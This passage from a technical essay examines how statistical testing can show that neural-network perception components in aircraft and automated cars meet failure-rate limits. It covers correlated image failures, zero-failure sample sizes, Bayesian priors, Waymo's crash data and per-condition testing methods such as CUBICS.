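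The tolerable miss rate depends on how many detections are required, which is a choice. If 5 detections in 12 images were enough, the network could miss about 17% of single images instead of 12.4%. The earlier analysis used this rule and allowed 19%. If images fail independently, a 19% miss rate leads to 4 overlooked signs in 10,000, twice Pai's limit. Pai concedes that the newer requirements are also too optimistic, because they leave out false alarms and confusion with other signs.

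The increase in the tolerable failure limit, from 0.0002 for the component to 0.124 for the network, comes entirely from assuming that the 12 images fail independently.

### When successive images fail together

That assumption is doubtful because successive images are a tenth of a second apart and the aircraft moves only about 1.5 metres between them. In the next table, the miss rate is still 10% of images, but the images are assumed to fail in groups, so the network misses either every image in a group or none of them.

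| Images that fail together | Probability of overlooking the sign | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.00005 | a quarter |
| 2 | 0.0013 | 6 times |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 18 times |
| 4 | 0.028 | 140 times |
| 12 | 0.1 | 500 times |

The limit no longer holds even if the images fail only in pairs. If all 12 fail together, the network would need a miss rate of 0.0002 per image instead of 0.1.

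Real failures are probably a mixture. Suppose low sun blinds the camera on 1% of approaches, and the network misses all 12 images. On the other approaches, it misses each image independently with a probability of about 9%. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the component overlooks about 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit. Nearly all of these signs are on the approaches with low sun. The component would stay within the limit only if such approaches were rarer than about 1.5 in 10,000. At that frequency, they raise the miss rate per image by less than 0.02 percentage points, so a test that only counts missed images would not reveal them.

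Pai admits that the images are not independent and gives two replies. The first is that the requirements meet the limit by construction, since they are derived from it mathematically. Random failures lie between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so on this argument any network that meets the requirements also meets the limit. The second is that the model only sets requirements, and engineers must verify the finished component on real, dependent images.

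The first reply does not hold for the requirement on single images. Suppose a network misses the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten, and in no other images. Its miss rate is 10%, so it meets the requirement, but it overlooks signs 500 times as often as the limit allows. The requirement can also reject a good network. If a network always missed the sign in the six most distant images and always found it in the six nearest, it would miss the sign in half of all images but would never overlook a sign for a whole approach.

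The second reply is better because Pai's list also includes the original requirement that the component overlook fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations. That requirement does not assume that failures are independent. If engineers test it on recordings of whole approaches, they will find out whether failures cluster, however they derived the 10%. The figure for single images is then a reasonable first goal for the people training the network, but it is not evidence that the aircraft is safe.

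Another requirement on the list limits the share of missed images within one approach to 18.7%, which allows 2 misses out of 12 but not 3. Applied to every approach, this limit would exclude the network that misses all 12. But a network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 10% would also exceed it on about 11% of approaches, even though that network easily meets the limit for overlooked signs. Engineers could instead measure how often the network misses several images in a row, as Burton recommends, and use the measured pattern in the calculation instead of the binomial formula.

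Testing whole approaches loses much of the derivation's advantage, because a limit of 2 in 10,000 approaches is much harder to test than a limit of 10% per image. Pai's estimate that 26,393 test images would be enough also assumes that the images are independent, so engineers could not take 12 images from each of 2,200 approaches. They would need recordings of many thousands of separate approaches, at different airports and in different light and weather.

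## How much testing shows that a limit is met

Pai's component for runway signs may overlook at most 2 signs in 10,000 approaches. To show that it stays within this limit, engineers need enough recorded approaches that a component above the limit would almost certainly overlook a sign in at least one. The number of approaches depends on the limit and on how sure the engineers want to be.

### Tests without a failure

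Suppose a network fails in a share p of all encounters, and engineers test it on n encounters drawn at random from real use. If the encounters are independent of one another, the chance that the network passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want this chance to be at most 5% for any network whose failure rate is at or above the limit L:

(1 − L)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − L) ≈ 3 / L

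The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − L) is about −L when L is small. Showing that a limit of 1 in 10,000 is met therefore requires about 30,000 encounters without a failure, and Pai's limit requires 15,000 approaches. The limit for the shutdown software at Sizewell B, 1 in 1,000 demands, would require only 3,000 demands, which helps to explain why statistical testing worked there. For 99.99% confidence, which Kläs and colleagues want, the 3 becomes 9.2.

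At 95% confidence, a network that fails more often than the limit allows has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread the 95% as the probability that a network which has passed meets the limit. Suppose developers submit 100 networks, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail slightly more often than the limit allows. All 10 good networks pass, but so do about 4 or 5 of the others, so almost a third of the networks that pass fail too often.

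### Tests with some failures

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good networks. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 encounters without a failure. The engineers can allow k failures if they test on more encounters. They then need an n for which a network exactly at the limit would rarely do so well:

Σ (n choose i) · Lⁱ · (1 − L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, for i from 0 to k

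With k = 0, the formula is the rule for tests without a failure. Solving it for L after a test gives the upper confidence bound on the network's failure rate. The stop-sign test, with its maximum of 148 misses, uses the same calculation at a higher confidence. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, the numbers are as follows.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a network at half the limit passes |
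|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 30,000 encounters but are willing to continue to 47,400 after one failure, a network exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance.

### Two sample sizes for the runway-sign detector

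Pai needs a sample size for a much more lenient limit, the 12.4% of single images in which the network may miss the sign. The requirement for the test is a miss rate of 10%. Pai takes half the gap between the two figures, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance, and wants the measured rate to be farther than that from the true one with a probability of at most 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives a sufficient number of images:

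n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With a tolerance ε of 0.012 and an error probability δ of 0.001, n is 26,393. Pai calls this a pessimistic figure and mentions that the normal approximation, which treats the measured rate as if it followed a bell curve, would give a smaller one. The formula is then

n ≈ z² · p(1 − p) / ε²

where z is 3.29 for an error probability of 0.001. At a miss rate p of 10%, it gives about 6,800 images.

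Most of the difference comes from the term p(1 − p), which measures how much the results vary from image to image. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every miss rate, so it must allow for the largest variation, 0.25, which occurs when the network misses half of the images. At a miss rate of 10%, the variation is 0.09. The ratio of these two values accounts for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality overstates how often large deviations occur.

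The smaller sample is adequate only if the miss rate is near 10%. At 12.4%, the same formula gives a sample of about 8,200 images. Engineers who don't want to guess the rate in advance can use the exact binomial bound, which also doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

Hoeffding's inequality is almost useless for rare failures because the sample size it requires grows with the square of 1/ε. Its one-sided version requires 150 million encounters without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, while the binomial calculation requires 30,000. All of these methods assume independent samples.

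### Limits too low to test

Testing becomes impractical when the limit is very low. For the airliner limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule of 3 divided by the limit requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that testers rarely have more than ten because such systems are expensive.

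One possible shortcut is for developers to correct each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 months. A flight control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, so its testers gain nothing unless they can process each input faster than the aircraft does. Developers of image networks can do that with enough computers, but they still have to record and label the encounters.

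Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask instead what a person should believe after watching a program run without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the program has run for t₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a million. Showing a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that the system has a 50% chance of running a million hours must have believed before the test that it had the same chance of running nearly that long.

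Littlewood and Strigini think such strict limits serve a purpose, because even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. But they conclude that nobody has a way to show that complex software meets the limit. As Daniels and Tudor observe, IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

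By these arguments, testing is feasible for some networks but not for others. Recording Pai's 15,000 approaches would be a large project, but a possible one. Lohn calculates that a network processing ten images a second, with nothing else in the system to correct its mistakes, would have to be right on 99.999997% of images to meet even aviation's loosest limit of one failure in 1,000 hours. Showing this by testing would take more than 100 million independent images without a mistake.

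### Images that nobody drew at random

All of these sample sizes assume that the engineers draw their tests at random from real use. In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos argue that people who build image collections hardly ever do this. These builders usually choose some classes, such as cats and dogs, and fill each one with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Sunny scenes and cooperative subjects are easier to photograph, so the collection may contain too many of them. Goldman and Tsotsos cite research in which image classifiers did much worse on new test images, even though the researchers had collected them by the same process as the original ones.

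They use a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared error of a measured accuracy:

error² = ρ² · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ²

N is the number of images the network could ever receive, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variation from image to image. ρ is the correlation between an image being in the test set and the network getting it right. In a random sample, ρ² is on average 1/(N − 1), so the population size cancels out and the error shrinks as n grows. If the collectors favour easy images, ρ² is larger and the population size no longer cancels out.

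Suppose a network misses 1% of pedestrians in the kind of pictures that collectors take and 2% of the pedestrians it will encounter in use. A million pictures would give a measured rate of 1% with a margin of 0.02 percentage points, and a second million would bring the result no closer to 2%. The margin doesn't include this error, because nobody can calculate ρ from the collection itself. Goldman and Tsotsos mention a survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of 10.

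They go too far when they conclude that a tester would need half of all possible images to get within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy. That calculation sets ρ at 0.1, which is possible when the sample is half the population but not when it is a tiny fraction. A bound they give themselves limits ρ to at most 1 in 10 million for a million images out of 10²⁰. For samples of realistic size, their mathematics supports only the weaker claim that the number of images by itself puts no useful limit on the error. That claim is still a serious objection to any failure rate measured on a public image collection.

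Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples work where someone can get them. A hospital could test a network on every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the result is a fair estimate for that hospital, though not for others. A company with cars on the road could pick random moments from their recordings and have people label the pedestrians, although the sample would represent only the streets and seasons in which the cars had driven. But 30,000 encounters with pedestrians sampled this way would be enough for a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the paper's subtitle, "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images", is too pessimistic for developers with a fleet and a lenient limit.

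### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Before a network's final test, engineers usually know how they trained it, which checks it has passed and how similar networks performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises the probability of the rates that best fit the results. But few engineers could justify the probability they assign to every rate, and using a standard prior for convenience can make the conclusion too optimistic.

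*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only part of a prior. Engineers state a belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the network fails in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters, and then observe the network in operation. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method reports the worst conclusion that any of them leads to.

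For a test without failures, the worst prior is easy to find. Let θ be the confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let L be the limit, which is higher than ε. A long run without failures counts most in the network's favour if a good network would nearly always achieve it and a bad one hardly ever would. The worst prior therefore makes the good network as bad as the statement allows, with a rate of exactly ε, and the bad one as good as possible, with a rate just above L. After n encounters without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the limit is at least

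θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

With a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, the engineers need the following numbers of encounters to reach 95%.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Encounters without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

A prior confidence of 50% therefore saves no testing compared with the ordinary rule's 30,000 encounters, although the result is now a probability that the network itself meets the limit. The prior must also be about a failure rate below the limit. If the engineers can say only that they are 80% confident the network meets the limit, then ε equals L, the two terms in n cancel, and their confidence stays at 80% however long the network runs without failing.

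In the worst case, a single failure reduces the confidence to zero, because the statement allows for the possibility that every good network is perfect, and a perfect network cannot fail. To continue, the engineers would need further prior evidence, for example that the failure rate is unlikely to be below some minimum.

The savings depend on how well the engineers can justify the first column. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for evidence from past projects. If all n earlier products succeeded and the observer started with no opinion, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight similar earlier networks, all with a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000. Showing such a rate for one of them takes 300,000 encounters without a failure. The next network may also differ from the earlier ones in a way that affects its failure rate.

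Zhao and colleagues suggest formal verification as another source. For some networks, a program can prove that the output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. If these proven regions covered 99.999% of the inputs the network will receive, and the network were right in all of them, it would fail in at most 1 of 100,000 cases. The engineers would still have to lower their confidence to allow for doubts about the proof tool and about whether the right answer is the same throughout each region. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional inputs. An image has thousands or millions of dimensions, and covering nearly all realistic images this way is far beyond what they demonstrate. They call the link between most development work and the failure rate an open problem and expect that experts will have to supply part of the prior.

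The method also assumes that the network and its operational profile stay the same, and that successive encounters are independent. Zhao and colleagues report that researchers believe dependence matters little when failures are absent or very rare, but they ask for more study. They consider changes in the profile a major problem for every argument based on operation. Conservative Bayesian inference is worth using when engineers have strong, specific evidence from earlier stages, because it shows how much of the conclusion comes from that evidence and how much from the test.

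### What 271 million miles can show

In 2016 it seemed that automated cars could never drive far enough for a direct test. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

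*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's estimates, among others, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This criticism does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated from the binomial formula. They used the normal approximation only where they expected more than 30 failures.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has driven almost the distance in the zero-failure calculation. In September 2026, it published an analysis of its miles without a human driver. Its data page lists 271.3 million of these miles up to the end of June and compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas.

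| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain this gap, because the binomial calculation for 3 observed crashes gives an upper limit of 7.75 expected crashes at 95% confidence.

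The human figure for injuries includes a correction for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, which Waymo takes to be 32% of the total. Without this correction, the reduction would still be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

Waymo's driving record does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. Their requirement of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. A single death, whoever was at fault, would raise it to 435 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test for a difference in deaths, and it counts them with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

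The comparison covers only ordinary streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which has much snow. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them to compare. Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts, who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

### From the fleet to a single network

Waymo's crash rate is for a whole system, which includes several kinds of sensor, maps, rules about where the cars may drive and staff who can advise a car remotely. It doesn't show how often any one network fails. Suppose a camera network misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the other sensors miss 1 in 10,000 of those. The car then overlooks one pedestrian in a million. The result would be the same if the camera network missed 1 in 10,000 and the other sensors missed 1 in 100 of those. A car that used the first camera network without the other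 sensors would be very dangerous, but its manufacturer could not learn this from Waymo's crash rate.

The recordings behind the crash rate are more useful for this purpose. A random sample of encounters from them would show how many pedestrians the camera network missed, even when nothing happened afterwards, but only for the version of the network the company tested.

### When the software changes

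Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools the miles because splitting them by version would make the results less certain, and notes that studies of other safety technology commonly do the same. It assesses each new version separately before release. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the service has prevented so far, but future passengers will ride with the newest version, which may have driven few miles.

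Under the zero-failure rule, a new software version must itself drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers, whose rate is 0.21 per million miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would take three and a half weeks to cover that distance. The 275 million miles needed for deaths would take 69 weeks, so a company that updates its software every few months would never reach them with a single version.

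Miles driven with the old version still provide some evidence about a new version that resembles it, but how much cannot be determined from the test numbers alone. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. They see no way to gain high confidence in a correction except to run the program for a long time without any failure arising from it. Zhao and colleagues mention extending their method to systems whose failure rate changes, which would require engineers to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old.

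For a single network, developers can do much of this testing before release, on recorded encounters. If the new version fails in none of 30,000 random encounters that they did not use to improve it, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000, without relying on the old version's record.

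## Whether one average failure rate holds across conditions

A test on 30,000 random encounters gives a failure rate averaged over the conditions in which they took place. Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs in clear weather and on 20% in fog. If fog accounts for 5% of the inputs, the average is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%. If fog accounts for 15%, the same network averages 3.85%. With a limit of 2%, it would pass in the first case and fail in the second. The average doesn't show that in both cases the network is 20 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in fog as in clear weather.

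### How much the mix of conditions matters

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a simple measure of how far the mix of conditions has shifted:

Δ = ½ · Σ |new share − old share|, summed over all conditions

In the example, the share of fog rises by 0.10 and the share of clear weather falls by 0.10, so Δ is 0.10. The average failure rate can change by at most Δ times the gap between the best and the worst condition. Here that is 0.10 × 19 percentage points, or 1.9 points, which is exactly the change from 1.95% to 3.85%. If the network failed on 2% of inputs in fog instead of 20%, the same shift would change the average by only 0.1 points. One average is therefore good enough for a network that does about equally well in every condition, but developers can only know whether theirs does by measuring the conditions separately.

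Testers can also sample conditions in the wrong proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have calculated this figure by weighting their separate accuracies for cats and dogs by the true shares.

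Weighting corrects the mix of cats and dogs but doesn't make up for having few dog images. The first tester has only 100, so the weighted accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 German cats and dogs would have a margin of 1.8 points.

Weighting failure rates by condition also requires knowing how often each condition actually occurs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes in passing that automated vehicles need the probabilities of conditions, not just a list of possible scenarios. Estimating a probability for every combination of weather, light and track would be infeasible, so Wiesbrock asks engineers only how often each individual condition occurs and how the conditions depend on one another, for example that it is warmer in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination.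 Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automated trains, whose surroundings are easier to describe than city streets.

In aviation, EASA expects test data to be complete, meaning that it covers the whole operating domain, and representative, meaning that it follows the domain's distribution. EASA and Collins Aerospace tried out a check for representativeness on a network that predicts how much longer a part will last. They compared the time spent in each kind of flight with the prescribed distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) points out that they did this for a single feature, which leaves open how to do it for many features at once.

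### A detector in clear weather and in fog

In August 2026, Benjamin Herd, Jessica Kelly and Mario Trapp published *CUBICS*, which describes a method of the same name that keeps the evidence from each combination of conditions separate. They trained the detector YOLOv12 on 70,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving images with the weather and time of day recorded. They tested it on about 10,000 other images and counted each labelled person as one trial. The table gives their counts for people and the uncertainty they calculated. The confidence intervals come from applying the binomial formula to the counts.

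| Condition | People | Found | Recall | 95% confidence interval | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65% to 66% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 64% to 66% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 53% to 63% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 22.7% | 8% to 45% | 0.0833 |

The fog barely changes the overall recall, which would be 0.04 percentage points higher without those 22 people. The researchers acknowledge that their count gives a distant, mostly hidden person the same weight as someone nearby in full view, so the table can't show how dangerous the misses were.

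The last column comes from subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It expresses the result of a test as an "opinion" with three parts that add up to 1. If the detector found r people and missed s, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In fog, belief in the detector is 5/24, disbelief is 17/24 and uncertainty is 2/24. The researchers get a single estimate of recall by adding half of the uncertainty to the belief. This gives 6/24, or 25%, although the detector found only 22.7% of the people. Adding one imaginary person found and one missed to the data would give the same result. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a company's past projects, (n + 1)/(n + 2), works the same way.

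The two imaginary cases matter most when there are few real ones. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Its plain recall for such trucks is 0%, while subjective logic gives an estimate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The researchers call the 0% figure overconfident, but its ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 97.5%, so an engineer who looked at the interval would not be misled.

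Every such opinion corresponds to an ordinary probability distribution for the recall. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) say in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that subjective logic does not replace probability theory. The practical advantage of subjective logic is that engineers can combine opinions within a larger safety argument and still see how much evidence supports each one. However, the formula measures only the amount of evidence, so 22 people on one foggy street give the same uncertainty as 22 people in 22 different towns.

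### Why the combined estimate is less certain

To get one figure for all conditions, the researchers weight each condition's opinion by how often the condition occurs. The estimated recall is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images. But the uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the 0.000081 they get by pooling all cases. For bicycles, cars and trucks, it is 15 to 25 times the pooled value. A pooled test would give an uncertainty of 0.00174 if it covered about 1,150 people instead of 24,650, and its 95% margin would be about 2.8 percentage points instead of 0.6.

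The researchers give two reasons for the difference. The opinions for conditions with few cases are very uncertain, and pooling averages out that uncertainty. The images also provide only an estimate of how often each condition occurs, and the combined figure includes the uncertainty in that estimate.

Much of the factor of 21 probably comes from the number of conditions. Pooling adds two imaginary cases in total, while the separate opinions add two for each condition. Five kinds of weather and three of light make 15 conditions, so the weighted average of their uncertainties is nearly 15 times the pooled value, even if the detector does equally well in all of them.

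The factor is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the pooled figure may be overconfident. If the images were a random sample of real use, each condition would appear about as often as it does in use, so the pooled margin of error would be about right however much recall varied. It would be somewhat too narrow, but only because people in the same image are not independent cases.

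The greater danger is that the mix of conditions in the test images differs from the mix in use, and neither margin allows for that. In the test, people in fog at dawn or dusk made up 0.1% of the total. If they made up 10%, overall recall would fall by 4 percentage points to about 61%, a drop larger than even the wider margin. Developers can calculate this only if they have kept separate counts for each condition, which is a better argument for the method than the factor of 21.

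### Improving the network or testing more

The researchers use the separate opinions to decide what engineers should do next: improve the network where recall is too low and uncertainty is small, or test more before deployment where recall appears adequate but uncertainty is large. The researchers put fog at dawn or dusk in the second group and recommend either restricting the car's use in those conditions or collecting more data on them.

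A recall of 25% is not adequate by any standard in the paper. The detector found 5 of 22 people, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 7.8% to 45.4%. Even the upper end is far below the detector's 65% recall in clear daylight. The rule does not cover conditions like this one, where recall is low and there is little data.

Comparing the whole interval with the requirement avoids the gap. Suppose the detector has to find at least 60% of people in every condition. In clear daylight the interval lies above 60%, so the detector passes. In fog at dawn or dusk it lies below 60%, so the engineers should improve the network or restrict its use now, since further tests would only show how far it falls short. On rainy nights the interval runs from 53% to 63%, so more testing could change the decision. The stop-sign test of Kläs and colleagues has the same three outcomes.

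Chance is unlikely to explain the result in fog, even though one of the 15 conditions had to come last. If the true recall in fog were 65%, the detector would find 5 or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 tests. But this calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that data from automated vehicles can cluster by route and weather. The 22 people may appear in only a few images. If one of those images shows a crowd far down the road, distance may explain most of the misses. An engineer could check this in a few minutes by looking at the images.

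### Doubts about the test data

A large number of cases does not help if the data leave out important conditions. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, try to include such doubts in the estimate. Their network found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. They suggest using the lower end of the 95% range, which is 95.6%, and then reduce it to 94% because the network's confidence scores do not quite match how often it is right.

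The last discount is for coverage, the share of the listed combinations of conditions that appear in the test data. Herd and Burton did not measure coverage, but calculated the effect of different values. The lower end of the range would fall to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage.

These discounts are hard to justify statistically. The network found 470 signs whatever its confidence scores were, so poor scores do not make the count less reliable. The effect of missing combinations depends on how often they occur. If the untested 10% of combinations account for only 1% of real encounters, even missing every sign in them would lower recall by only 1 percentage point. If they account for half of all encounters, 70% is far too optimistic a lower limit. Herd and Burton concede that someone still needs to check how well their ranges capture the statistical uncertainty.

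Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, apply the same logic to whole safety requirements. Developers often don't know how a measured quantity relates to a requirement, or which target value would show that the network meets it. The method combines opinions about the network's properties with opinions about the evidence for them to work out how much confidence the evidence supports. This addresses the step from test results to a safety claim, which Burton had called a leap of faith. The result still depends on the opinions engineers put in, and the calculation for construction signs shows how much a questionable discount can change it.

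### Spending test effort according to risk

Developers can't test every combination thoroughly, so they have to decide where to test most. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception*, Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues (2022) break the acceptable risk down into numerical targets for the individual networks in a car's perception system. They then divide the operating domain into small parts and allocate tests to each according to its risk. The paper also relates the required coverage and confidence to the safety integrity levels in the standards.

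Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs in clear weather and 20% in fog, and fog accounts for 5% of real use. About half of all failures then occur in fog. If a failure is equally dangerous in both conditions, developers who divide 10,000 test encounters by risk would run about 5,000 of them in fog, instead of the 500 that match fog's share of real use.

| | Tests divided by frequency | Tests divided by risk |
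|---|---|---|
| Encounters in fog | 500 | 5,000 |
| Margin of the failure rate in fog | 3.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Margin of the average with 5% fog | 0.26 points | 0.27 points |
| Margin of the average with 15% fog | 0.55 points | 0.29 points |

The developers measure the failure rate in fog about three times as precisely and lose almost no precision on the overall average. They also have a much better estimate if fog turns out to be more common than they thought. They must weight the results, because the unweighted average of this test would be 10.5%. They also need rough failure rates before they can divide the tests, so they have to run a small test before the main one.

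*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) addresses the case where the mix of conditions changes after testing. It estimates the failure rate in a condition as 1/(t + 2) after t tests without a failure, then multiplies this by the condition's share of real use to get its contribution to the overall failure rate. If fog makes up 5% of use and the network has passed 998 tests in fog, fog contributes 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000. If fog's share rises to 15%, the developers need 2,998 successful tests in total to keep its contribution at that level.

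Dividing tests by risk can leave rare conditions with very lenient limits. If a condition accounts for 0.1% of encounters, a failure rate of 1 in 100 in that condition adds only 1 in 100,000 to the average, and by the zero-failure rule, about 300 encounters without a failure are enough to show that the rate is no higher. But if the overall limit is 1 in 10,000, people in that condition would face 100 times the permitted average. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* therefore sets a minimum success rate for each critical condition alongside the weighted average. If the minimum is 95%, a condition with 86% success fails, however rare it is.

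### The cost of more conditions

Demonstrating such minimums takes a lot of testing. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a failure, and showing it separately in each of 15 conditions takes 450,000. Each new characteristic multiplies the number of conditions, so ten characteristics with three values each give 59,049 combinations.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They divided its four main measurements, such as the difference in height and the time until the aircraft are closest, into 100, 32, 32 and 60 steps, which gives more than 6 million combinations. Some of these are physically harmless. For instance, if the aircraft will pass in a few seconds, a large difference in height cannot shrink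 enough to cause a collision. By removing impossible and harmless combinations, they reduced the number to be tested by about 60%.

Stefani and colleagues count a combination of conditions as covered if the tests include at least one case of it. At 95% confidence, one success in a combination rules out only failure rates above 95%, so full coverage is weak evidence of how often the network fails. Stefani and colleagues describe it as a precondition for correct behaviour, not a guarantee. Unlike a failure rate, a coverage measure can reveal combinations that nobody has tested.

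Finer division also makes errors in the recorded conditions more harmful. In a simulation with eight conditions and 5,000 trials, *CUBICS* recovered the known failure rates, but the simulation had no such errors. On the road, a car's estimate of whether it is raining may be uncertain. The method then splits each case, so that a miss with an 80% chance of rain counts as 0.8 misses in rain and 0.2 in dry weather.

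That doesn't help if the record is wrong. Suppose someone records 1% of the people in clear daylight, 42 in all, as being in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector found about 27 of them, so its recall in fog appears to rise from 23% to 50%. The researchers report that uncertainty increases with such mistakes. By their formula, however, the uncertainty for fog would fall from 0.083 to 0.030 because the misfiled people count as extra evidence, so the engineers would be more confident in a worse estimate. Developers should check the records for rare conditions by hand, which is quick because there are so few.

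Even correctly recorded conditions may be too coarse. The researchers mention that failures may cluster among people in dark clothing at night, a group their conditions do not distinguish. The recall for a clear night is then an average over different clothing, and it changes if people dress differently in winter. Their method also gives old cases the same weight as new ones, so it responds slowly if the failure rate within a condition changes. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose a rule that lowers confidence as soon as a check during operation fails, and accept that this departs from standard probability theory.

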